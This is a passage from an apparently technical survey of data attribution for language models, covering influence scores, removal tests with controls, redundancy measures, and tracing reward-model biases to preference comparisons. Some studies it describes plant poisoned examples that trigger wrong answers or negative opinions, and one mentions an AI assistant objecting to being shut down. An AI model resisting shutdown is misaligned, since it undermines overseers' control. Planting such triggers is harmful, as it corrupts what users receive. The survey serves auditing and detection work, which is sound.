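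A model trained on only a tenth of the data is worse in general, as the CIFAR-10 networks were, so it may lose a behaviour even if one of the comparisons that support it is still in the training data.

### When removing everything relevant isn't enough

Deleting every item that looks relevant avoids relying on random removal to catch them all, but the search for those items can miss duplicates. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the passages.

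Some of the surviving passages had near-duplicates in the data, and others had shorter fragments scattered through it. A few, such as passages that count upwards, were easy for a model to predict without having seen them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that only partly matched a passage, about 1% survived. Likewise, a removal test on preference data may fail only because the filter was too narrow. For example, a filter for the word "mushroom" would miss a comparison in which the user asks about a "white toadstool".

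Facts are even harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half, if that half was uncommon. Accuracy on the facts their training data supported fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for one model, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for another trained on Wikipedia.

These small falls make the facts look more redundant than they were. The first model had learned about 113 of 601 facts, and its filtered counterpart failed on 52 of those, or 46%. The filtered Wikipedia model failed on 261 of about 660 learned facts, or 40%. The averages moved so little because the filtered models also got some new facts right. For instance, after "Warsaw" was removed from the data, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A removal test should count how many individual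 answers change in each direction, since an average can hide most of the changes.

### Measures of redundancy

Several measures try to summarise redundancy in a single number. The ratio of the two largest influences, which Meeus and colleagues used, is close to 1 when an item has at least one near-equal substitute. Another candidate is the effective number of supporters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^+\right)^2}{\sum_i (s_i^+)^2}$$

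Here $s_i^+$ is an item's influence score if positive and zero otherwise. Five equal scores give 5, and one large score among many tiny ones gives a number close to 1. The share of the total positive score held by the top few items measures concentration more directly. A count of distinct content leaves out influence and gives the number of different things the supporting items teach, with close copies counted as one.

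The table applies all four to idealised cases with no noise. It assumes that interchangeable comparisons are close copies of each other and that the rest differ in content.

| Case | Support size | Ratio of top two | Effective supporters | Share of top three | Distinct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison is enough, and there is only one | 1 | very large | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Any one of five is enough | 5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 1 |
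| All three are needed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| A majority of 103 to 100 | 4 | 1 | 103 | 3% | 103 |

No measure matches the support size in every row. The ratio doesn't show whether there are two supporters or a hundred. The effective number treats all supporters as substitutes, so it is too high when the behaviour depends on all of them or when opposing comparisons nearly balance them. The top share has the same problem and also depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. The count of distinct items is useful mainly alongside the effective number. Five supporters with one distinct item suggest that someone copied a comparison, perhaps along with a mistake in its label. A filter that removed the copies would leave the behaviour in place but cut its support size from 5 to 1.

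Noise badly affects some of these measures. For a unique record in the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, self-influence alone makes the loss vary between models with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The difference between two groups of 500 models then has a standard error of about 0.045. Even if the other 1,499 records had no real influence, the largest of their scores would typically reach 0.15 by chance. Dividing the self-influence of 1.41 by 0.15 gives 9.4, close to the reported ratio of 9.1. That ratio may therefore reflect little more than the number of models, and using 4,000 models instead of 1,000 would roughly double it. The ratio of 1.3 for duplicated records is more reliable because the second-largest influence there was about 0.38, far above what chance would produce.

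Chance scores distort the effective number more. When only one record supports a behaviour, including the chance scores of the 1,499 irrelevant records raises the effective number of supporters to about 227. The record responsible for all of the effect would hold just 5% of the total positive score. Discarding scores below four standard errors brings the effective number back to about 1, but would also discard the many small contributions behind a narrow majority.

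### Heavy-tailed influence in large models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how concentrated influence is in large language models. It used models of up to 52 billion parameters and scored millions of passages from the original training text, not preference data. For most of the outputs studied, the largest scores followed a power law, so extreme scores were rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

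Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure. If many passages push an output up or down at random and their effects mostly cancel, counting only the positive scores exaggerates these passages' importance and so understates how concentrated the influence is. They also report power-law fits so heavy-tailed that the standard deviation is infinite for three outputs. A measure that squares the scores, as the effective number does, then depends largely on whether the search included the few most influential passages.

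They concluded that typical outputs came from many passages rather than a handful. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the whole output by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight outputs they plotted had a score above 1. Scores that low are far too small for one passage to account for an output.

The low scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. A passage that first taught a model an answer may, like the mushroom comparisons, have a small score once the model knows the answer well. Near-duplicates of the passage can also hide its importance. The scores do show that adding one more copy of any single passage would not change these outputs much.

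### Scoring sets instead of single items

Heo and colleagues correct for some redundancy without retraining by adding a term for each pair of items to the usual sum of influence scores. In logistic regression, the term is positive for two similar items with the same label, so removing both has a larger effect on the loss than the sum predicts. For similar items with opposite labels, it is negative. A count of distinct content could easily miss this difference by treating two comparisons with the same text and opposite labels as copies, even though they train the model in opposite directions. The corrected estimates tracked actual retraining better than plain sums on all six combinations of dataset and model tested, from logistic regression to a small image network.

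The correction from the pair terms is still too small when the change is large, because they extrapolate from the same point as the plain influence scores, where the loss is nearly flat. In the mushroom example with a margin of 5, the loss on a mushroom comparison is 0.007. Plain influence scores predict that removing all three comparisons would raise it by 0.006, and adding the pair terms brings the prediction to 0.008. Retraining without the three comparisons would raise it by 0.69.

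Schoenegger and Roth (2026) report in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that the highest-ranked training examples often repeat each other or are outliers that rank highly for many unrelated outputs. They scored each selection of examples by how well a weighted mix of the examples' gradients could reproduce the gradient of the output to be explained. By this measure, picking the top few examples often did worse than picking at random. Their alternative is to choose examples from the top 100 that are influential and also represent the rest of that group.

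That is a sensible way to choose five comparisons for a person to read, but it is wrong for a removal test because it deliberately leaves out near-duplicates, which would stay in the training data and preserve the behaviour. An auditor could use the representative examples to understand what the supporting comparisons have in common, then remove every comparison that resembles them.

### Larger models find more duplicates

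Whether two comparisons resemble each other depends on the model as well as the text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that a document and its translation produce in models of different sizes. In weaker models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents, because language affected the gradients more than meaning did. In more capable models, the gradients pointed in increasingly similar directions, so training on a document and its translation had an effect closer to training on the same document twice.

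They turn this into an estimate of how many independent documents a dataset is worth. If a share $w_z$ of the documents express meaning $z$, the effective number of meanings is $K_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_z w_z^2$, which is the formula for effective supporters applied to content. Let $\rho$ measure how similarly the model treats two documents with the same meaning, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identically. Then $n$ documents are worth about

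$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K_{\text{eff}}}$$

For example, 1,000 documents that express 100 meanings equally often are equivalent to 500 independent documents when $\rho$ is 0.1, 167 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. The same dataset contains less variety for a more capable model.

The evidence for the training effect is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats because the largest model they trained for this purpose, with 344 million parameters, was too small to recognise many paraphrases. Grosse and colleagues found a compatible pattern in larger models. They studied a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. The most influential training passages for a model with 810 million parameters only shared phrases with the conversation, such as "continue existing", while those for a model with 52 billion parameters included a scene from a novel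 in which a computer doesn't want its crew to leave.

If preference tuning works the same way, the support size of a behaviour will depend on the size of the model. A small model might learn caution about mushrooms only from the three comparisons that mention them. A larger one might learn it from comparisons about medicines or electrical wiring, in which case removing the three would change nothing. A developer who finds a small support set in a smaller model therefore has to repeat the removal test in the model that people will use.

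## Checking influence scores against actual retraining

Few developers could retrain a large model a thousand times, so most audits would have to rely on influence scores from one or a few training runs. Whether that is safe depends on how well the scores predict the effect of removing training items and retraining. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this on language models. In most, the scores ranked training items better than chance, but only roughly, and the ranking changed with the order of the data, the quantity measured and the loss used to compute the gradients.

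### Fifty items and fifty seeds

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran an unusually thorough test of removing single items. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, 50 of which they had picked at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed started from the same parameters and used the same batches in the same order, apart from the missing passage.

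They then measured how much each removal changed the loss on 487 other passages, averaged over the seeds. They compared the order of these effects with the order of the influence scores using rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Their own method, LoRIF, which compresses the stored gradients, reached 0.397, and LoGra reached 0.365.

If the scores and the true effects followed normal distributions, a correlation of 0.40 would give the most influential of the 50 passages about a 35% chance of scoring in the top five, compared with 10% in a random order. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, since some noise remains in the measured effects even after 50 seeds. But the scores were also averaged over 50 models, and an auditor with a single model would have noisier ones. Most randomly chosen passages probably have tiny effects, so the test is better evidence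 about ordering ordinary items than about finding a few decisive ones.

Training a model with the items and a model without them from the same seed, and comparing the two as a pair, can greatly reduce the number of models needed. The earlier estimate for reward models was that detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 800 models with the items and 800 without. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs are enough. Long training runs can diverge even from the same starting point, which would lower the correlation and increase the number of pairs needed.

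Li, Le and colleagues also tested six methods on the full set of 232,585 passages. They retrained GPT-2 on random halves of the data and checked how well the summed scores of the included passages predicted each model's loss.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Time to score 487 test passages |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (a detailed approximation of the Hessian) | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
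| LoGra | 0.31 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity without the Hessian | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

The fifth row is discouraging for work on preference data, because its score lost most of LoGra's predictive power in this test. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of score for DPO when they replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix.

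Removing groups of passages gave clearer results. For each of ten test passages, removing the 128 training passages with the highest LoRIF scores, 0.06% of the data, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by 0.87. Removing the top 25% raised it by 13.1. Removing the top 128 had about 30 times as much effect per passage as removing the top 25%, so influence was fairly concentrated at the top of the ranking. The experiment had no random removals, and models with less data also trained for fewer steps. But removing the 128 lowest-scoring passages, which shortened training by the same number of steps, lowered perplexity by 0.07, so the lost steps can't explain the 0.87 rise.

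### Scores that depend on the order of the data

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images of the digit 1. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which adds up gradient similarities over saved checkpoints) each flagged noticeably different sets of items when the random seed changed.

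Their alternative is to define an item's influence as how easy it is to tell models trained with the item from models trained without it. Suppose a tester sees the result of one training run and has to guess whether the item was missing. Let $\alpha$ be the false alarm rate, the share of runs with the item that the tester wrongly labels as runs without it, and let $\beta$ be the share of runs without the item that the tester misses. If both groups of results follow normal distributions with the same spread, a single number describes the tester's best possible performance:

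$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the tester spots 6% of the runs without the item when $\mu$ is 0.1 and 91% when $\mu$ is 3.

The average effect of removing a training item doesn't show how much that effect varies between training runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful training items. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who retrains once will certainly gain from removing the first item and probably gain nothing from removing the second. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the best has a 65% chance of gaining a full point from removing the second.

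Adding ordinary variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, shows why neither item is simply more influential than the other:

| Item removed | Gain in accuracy | Spotted at 5% false alarms | Spotted at 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 points every time | 7.4% | 57.9% |
| Second | 1 point in one run out of ten | 10.9% | 54.8% |

A strict tester can detect the second item more easily than the first, and a lenient tester the reverse. Panda and colleagues recover a single ranking by arguing that training consists of many small steps whose combined evidence approaches the normal case, so $\mu$ is enough to rank the items. That may hold for someone who watches every step, but it is less convincing for a finished behaviour that appears in one run out of ten, which is far from normally distributed.

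Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs per item, so f-INE estimates it from a single run. At many points during training, it measures how closely the gradient of a test question matches the gradient of a batch that contains the item, and does the same for a batch that doesn't. The score is high if the two sets of measurements are easy to tell apart. However, the model trains on the item throughout the run, so f-INE never measures a model trained without it, which is also the main limitation of influence functions.

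In the main language model test, Panda and colleagues tried to detect planted training examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a dataset of about 1,000 example answers, after adding 50 examples on each of two topics that pushed the model towards a negative opinion of the topic. Over three runs, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted examples on one topic in the top fifth of the data. The figure for LESS, which averages gradient similarities over training, was 44%, and chance would give 20%. An auditor using f-INE would therefore have to read roughly 220 examples to find about 30 of the 50. Panda and colleagues didn't remove the flagged examples and retrain, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting them would have restored the model's opinions.

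### The quantity behind the score

Two methods can also give different results because they estimate different effects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has no definite meaning until one states its counterfactual specification. This consists of the quantity measured on the model, the change made to the training item, and the training that follows the change.

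The first test used logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where each version of influence can be calculated exactly. Rankings of items by their effect on the loss and by their effect on the raw score of the correct class agreed on the order of only 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings from removing an item and from giving it extra weight agreed on 99% of pairs when the extra weight was tiny and 89% when it was large. Approximation error did not cause the disagreements in these two comparisons. Rankings from one step of training and from full re-optimisation agreed on 52% of pairs, barely more than chance. In a small image network, the rankings from removal and extra weight were practically unrelated. This may be due to the effect of extra training on an unfinished network, which Bae and colleagues described.

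Li, Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In one version of the data, 500 items had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation from a different question. Influence on the explanation was much better than influence on the answer at finding the mismatched explanations. For finding wrong answers, average precision (the average share of correct hits going down the ranking) was 0.64 to 0.94 for influence on the answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 for influence on the explanation, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance.

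In another version, they planted 500 examples that taught the model to answer wrongly under particular conditions, and it did so 81% of the time. For each method, they removed the 500 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and repeated this with three seeds. The answer logit is the model's raw score for the planted answer, and the answer margin is that score minus the highest competing score. The response loss is calculated over the whole response.

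| Method and quantity measured | Share of planted examples removed | Wrong-answer rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 11% | 81% |
| TracIn, explanation loss | 11% | 80% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5% |
| TRAK, answer margin | 20% | 80% |
| LESS, response loss | 11% | 62% |
| Removal of all planted examples | 100% | 5% |

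Depending on the quantity scored, removing the set TracIn selected either ended the behaviour or did no better than removing a random set. The response loss worked poorly because it averages over every word, so the long explanation outweighed the short answer. An audit of refusals has the same problem if it scores the probability of one complete refusal text. The margin between refusing and answering measures the behaviour more directly.

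The table also shows that a method can find relevant examples even when removing them has no visible effect. TRAK found almost twice as many planted examples as random selection did, but the remaining 80% still taught the behaviour. Testing a method on a behaviour supported by 500 examples is therefore a poor way to tell whether it can find the examples behind a behaviour that rests on only three.

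The LESS result shows why one retraining run is not enough. The removed examples contained no more planted ones than a random set, yet the wrong-answer rate fell by an average of 19 points across three runs with different seeds. The standard deviation was 29 points, which suggests that the rate fell sharply in one run and hardly changed in the other two. Someone who had done only that one run might have concluded that LESS had found the cause.

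Comparing against random removals is just as important as using several seeds. In an experiment on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the 1% that TracIn ranked as most harmful when measuring the score of the correct class. About 97% of the removed images were mislabelled, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Removing a random 1% lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, so the targeted removal did a point better than its control. Without that control, cleaning the data would have appeared to do damage. However, removing a random 5% lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, so shifts of a point or two probably came from retraining, regardless of which images were removed.

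### Giving well-learned items their weight back

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$, which shrinks the scores of well-learned comparisons, has a counterpart in ordinary language model training. If the model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this factor from the scores by computing their gradients from a different loss, the negative log-odds $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, without changing how the model is trained.

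They tested the change by removing the documents that scored highest for a set of facts and retraining with eight seeds. At the largest removal size, factual accuracy fell by 8% when TRAK chose the documents with its standard loss and by 40% with the new loss. Also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document increased the fall for EK-FAC from 30% to 46%. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the loss used for scoring. Other weaknesses remain. In a separate test with invented facts, TRAK and EK-FAC found a smaller share of the responsible documents as more documents taught the same fact. Keyword search did well throughout that test, so it is worth running alongside any influence method.

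Carrying the idea over to preference data is simple, although Yu and colleagues didn't try it. The model's probability for the correct label is $\sigma(m)$, and its negative log-odds are

$$-\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\sigma(m)}=-m$$

The gradient of $-m$ has no shrinking factor. Using it would multiply the scores of the three mushroom comparisons, each at a margin of 5, by about 149. If the scores leave out the Hessian, an unrelated comparison could then match a mushroom comparison's score only if their gradients overlapped completely, whereas before a 1.4% overlap was enough. The scores still wouldn't predict the size of the effect, but the three comparisons would be much more likely to reach the top of the list.

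### Changing an item's weight or its content

Deleting a training item and doubling its weight are the interventions closest to what an influence function estimates. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested both on four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour they studied was abstention, which is declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data and selected the 2.5% of items that seemed to support abstention most and the 2.5% that seemed to oppose it most. They then retrained with each set deleted or its weight doubled, always in the same data order, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random sets.

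The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Varying the weights further didn't produce a steady trend. Deletion also had little effect in a similar experiment on refusals of harmful requests, with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2-7B. The model's score on the safety test HarmBench was 0.841 with all the data. It fell to 0.825 without the items that supposedly supported refusal, and also to 0.825 without those that supposedly opposed it. Deleting random items lowered it more, to 0.806.

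Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with abstentions. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random items rewritten | "Supporting" items rewritten | "Opposing" items rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
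| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting the selected items worked better than rewriting random ones in every model, and rewriting answers in the opposite direction reduced abstention. The scores therefore identified useful items to rewrite, even though deleting the same items had little effect.

One explanation is that the behaviour had no support set within the deleted 2.5%, either because the model already abstained before fine-tuning or because many other items taught it to. In that case, deletion would fail even if the influence scores were accurate. The success of rewriting doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour, because many of the selected items were questions with no good answer, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Such questions are well suited to teaching abstention, whatever their original answers taught.

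In preference data, the nearest equivalent to rewriting is swapping which response is labelled as better. Ending a behaviour usually takes fewer label changes than removals, so an auditor could use swaps as a more sensitive second test of a shortlist. However, the number of swaps needed isn't the support size.

### Middling scores and useful comparisons

A comparison with a high score isn't necessarily good to train on. Zhang and colleagues trained two small language models with DPO on 5,000 comparisons and scored each comparison by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of 3,000 others. They split the 5,000 into thirds by score, continued training the models on each third separately, and measured the results on 300 new comparisons.

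Training on the lowest third made the models worse, until on average they favoured the losing response. The highest third helped at first, but then the loss on new comparisons rose while the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which a few margins become very wide while many others shrink. Only the middle third gave steady improvement, so Zhang and colleagues propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only the comparisons with middling scores.

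Their explanation is that people's preferences vary, so the 3,000 comparisons are an imperfect guide to what people want, and the highest-scoring comparisons fit that guide too closely. This is plausible, but each experiment continued from a model already trained on all 5,000 comparisons. The results therefore show which comparisons are useful for further training, but not which ones the model needed in the first place.

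An auditor looking for thin support should read the highest-scoring comparisons first. Truncation discards these, so it could remove the few comparisons that a behaviour rests on. Scoring 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours on one H100 chip for a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a faster rule that takes about five minutes. Part of that rule is to discard comparisons with unusually wide margins, which could include all three about mushrooms.

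### From a score to a removal test

None of these studies removed a handful of preference comparisons and retrained, so their results apply only roughly to that case. They support using influence scores to decide which comparisons to test first. For this, an auditor should measure something close to the behaviour, such as the margin between refusing and answering, and average the scores over several training runs.

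The shortlist then needs a removal test with controls. If it has 40 comparisons, the auditor trains some models without those 40 and others without each of 19 random sets of 40 comparisons on similar subjects. If the shortlist were no better than a random set, it would have only a one in 20 chance of producing the largest fall in the behaviour. With three seeds for each of the 20 sets and three runs on the full data, the test takes 63 training runs. Using the same seeds for every set reduces the noise, and removing equal numbers of comparisons keeps the length of training the same. If results differ sharply between the three seeds, as they did for LESS, the auditor needs more seeds.

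If the behaviour falls below its threshold without the shortlist and survives the random removals, the support size is at most 40. Removing only the top 20, and then only the top 10, may lower that limit, although the smallest set may not consist of the highest-ranked items. Adding up scores until they reach the threshold can't replace these tests, because it would have missed the support set of three in the mushroom example. If removing the shortlist changes nothing, the scores may have ranked the wrong comparisons first, and the behaviour could still depend on a few untested ones.

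## Reward models and the comparisons that bias them

A shortlist of suspect comparisons is easier to test on a reward model than on a finished chatbot, because a reward model learns directly from the comparisons. Several studies have traced reward models' faults to particular comparisons. These studies altered hundreds or thousands of comparisons at a time, so they are better evidence of which data biases a reward model than of how few comparisons can cause a bias.

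### Finding planted errors with influence scores

Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, and flipped 6.56% of the labels (984) to favour the longer response. In a second sample of 15,000, they flipped 4.17% (about 626) to favour the more flattering response, as rated by two language models. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each sample and used influence scores to try to find the flipped labels.

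Each score estimates how much a comparison raises or lowers the loss on a separate validation set. The validation set for length held 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter response won, and the one for flattery held 171 in which the less flattering response won. Min and colleagues made both sets by filtering existing comparisons, the first by token count and the second by the flattery ratings.

The influence formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, which for the 42 million parameters they trained would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They avoid it with two shortcuts. The first, an existing method called DataInf, treats the Hessian as an average of one simple matrix per comparison and swaps the order of two operations: it inverts each simple matrix and then averages, instead of averaging first and inverting the result. If $g$ is the gradient of the validation loss and $v_i$ the gradient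 of comparison $i$, the score becomes, up to its sign and a constant factor,

$$g\cdot v_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{(g\cdot v_j)(v_j\cdot v_i)}{\lambda+\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

The first term is gradient similarity. The second corrects for the resistance of the other comparisons, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. The formula uses only products of two gradients, so it doesn't require storing or inverting a large matrix. If $\lambda$ is large, the correction vanishes and leaves only gradient similarity, which predicted the effects of retraining poorly in the tests on GPT-2.

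The second shortcut compresses the gradients. The method shuffles each gradient's 42 million numbers, gives each a random plus or minus sign, and adds them up in 65,536 bins. The random signs make unrelated entries cancel on average, so the products between gradients stay roughly the same. For 100,000 comparisons, this reduces storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression takes about 11 hours, and scoring the comparisons afterwards takes 92 seconds. An auditor checking many behaviours has to compress the gradients only once.

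Min and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped comparison scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
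| Distance from the validation set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation items | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence scores also did better than asking GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro which response was more helpful, though both models date from 2024 and current ones might do better.

These are good results for a ranking, but the auditor would still have a lot to read. A threshold that catches 80% of the labels flipped for length also flags 34% of the unflipped comparisons. The auditor would have to read about 5,500 comparisons to find 787 flipped ones. For flattery, they would have to read about 7,850, more than half of the data, to find 500.

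Finding five decisive comparisons would be much harder than finding a pattern among 984 planted errors, where catching a tenth of them is enough. Suppose a behaviour rested on five of the 15,000 comparisons, and influence scores separated those five from the rest as well as they separated the labels flipped for length. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions, each of the five would have about a 10% chance of reaching the top 100. An auditor who read the top 100 would find, on average, 0.5 of the five.

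The planted errors may also be easier to score. They contradict most of the other labels, so the reward model tends to fit them less well and their gradients stay larger. Nothing contradicts the mushroom comparisons, and their scores shrink as the model learns them.

### Correcting the labels and checking real ones

Min and colleagues then reversed the labels that their scores ranked as most harmful and trained new reward models. The table gives the share of validation comparisons that each model ordered correctly. The last column, which isn't in their paper, is the average of the other two, weighted by the size of each set.

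| Training labels | Shorter response is better (2,629) | Longer response is better (3,492) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
| 6.56% flipped to favour length | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| The same, then the top 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| The same, then the top 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |

The planted errors lowered accuracy on the first set by 8.6 points, and reversing an equal number of suspect labels restored it. But the combined figures are all slightly below 50%, so even the reward model trained on the original labels did no better than guessing. Reversing labels made the model favour shorter responses and hardly improved its ability to identify the better response.

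The flattery experiment is more convincing on this point. Combined accuracy was 67.9% with the original labels, fell to 64.2% after the planted errors, and rose to 70.1% after reversing the top 6.26%. Min and colleagues suggest that their method also corrected errors already in Anthropic's data. They may be right, but the gain over the original labels is only seven comparisons out of 321, and they used the same validation comparisons to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the result.

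Their survey of the original labels is better evidence that such errors exist. They trained on the data without planted errors, took the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores for length, and shuffled the responses so that four people could judge them without seeing the labels. Two of the judges co-wrote the study. The judges disagreed with the original label in 47 cases, against 13 in a random 100. For flattery, the counts were 55 and 33. A developer who reads the top of the list will therefore find real mistakes faster than one who reads at random, several times as fast for length and somewhat faster for flattery.

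These results don't give a support size. Flipping the 984 labels created a measurable bias, but Min and colleagues didn't test whether flipping 50 would have. They also didn't remove or correct only the 47 real mistakes and retrain, which would have been the most direct test of whether a small group of labels supported a bias in the original data.

### The validation set defines the behaviour

In another experiment, Min and colleagues searched for the same length errors using a validation set in which the longer response was always better. The AUC fell to 0.202. They correctly describe this as worse than a random classifier, but an AUC that far below 0.5 means that the ranking is informative but reversed. Reversing it would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the 0.800 from the original set. A label flipped to favour a longer response helps a reward model on comparisons where the longer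 response is better, so the scores were correct for this validation set.

The validation set also has to resemble the training data. Replacing it with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, again with the shorter response as winner, lowered the AUC to 0.620. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts and responses from a newer model. The validation set's size mattered much less, since about 50 comparisons from a source similar to the training data were enough for nearly the full result on length.

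An auditor therefore defines the behaviour by choosing the validation set. With a general set of good answers, influence scores would mostly trace what makes answers good in general. To trace the mushroom refusal, the auditor would need perhaps 50 mushroom questions, each with a refusal and a direct answer. The auditor would write those only if they already suspected the behaviour, so influence scores are much more useful for explaining a known oddity than for discovering one.

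A recent experiment shows what can happen to behaviours outside the target. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, adjusted the weight of every comparison in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset, to make a 9-billion-parameter reward model less dependent on length and formatting. Their measure, called susceptibility, is closely related to an influence score but doesn't require inverting the Hessian. They sample many parameter settings close to the trained model and record two losses for each: the loss on a comparison and the loss on a benchmark. If settings that fit the comparison better also do better on the benchmark, extra weight on that comparison should help. In symbols, the susceptibility is

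$$\chi_i=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_i-L\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the benchmark loss, $\ell_i$ the loss on comparison $i$ and $L$ the average training loss. A positive value means that more weight on the comparison would raise the benchmark loss.

The benchmark, RM-Bench, presents the same correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, and the incorrect one does in the Hard part. Wang and colleagues looked for weights that would make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, then retrained it. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy, while overall accuracy stayed at about 66%. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both parts, so this trade is desirable because it narrowed the gap between them from 45 points to 17.

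But the reweighted model did far worse on safety prompts that it should have favoured answering. The target hadn't treated those prompts separately. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed the link with an ablation test. They then set a finer target, with separate measurements for each of five subject areas. This raised accuracy on Hard by less than the first target had (10.2 points), but it improved overall accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 under the first target.

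Of the experiments on reward models, the one on this side effect comes closest to studying a behaviour with a small support set. It started from an unexpected change, traced it to a small group of comparisons and tested that group directly. The weights also worked, without being recalculated, on models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly on a model from another family. So for broad biases like these, a smaller model can be a reasonable guide to which comparisons matter in a larger one. This is less clear for a behaviour taught by three comparisons, since larger models may learn it from less similar examples.

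### Describing what a dataset rewards

Another approach starts with the data, so nobody has to name the behaviour in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a long list of numbers from a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

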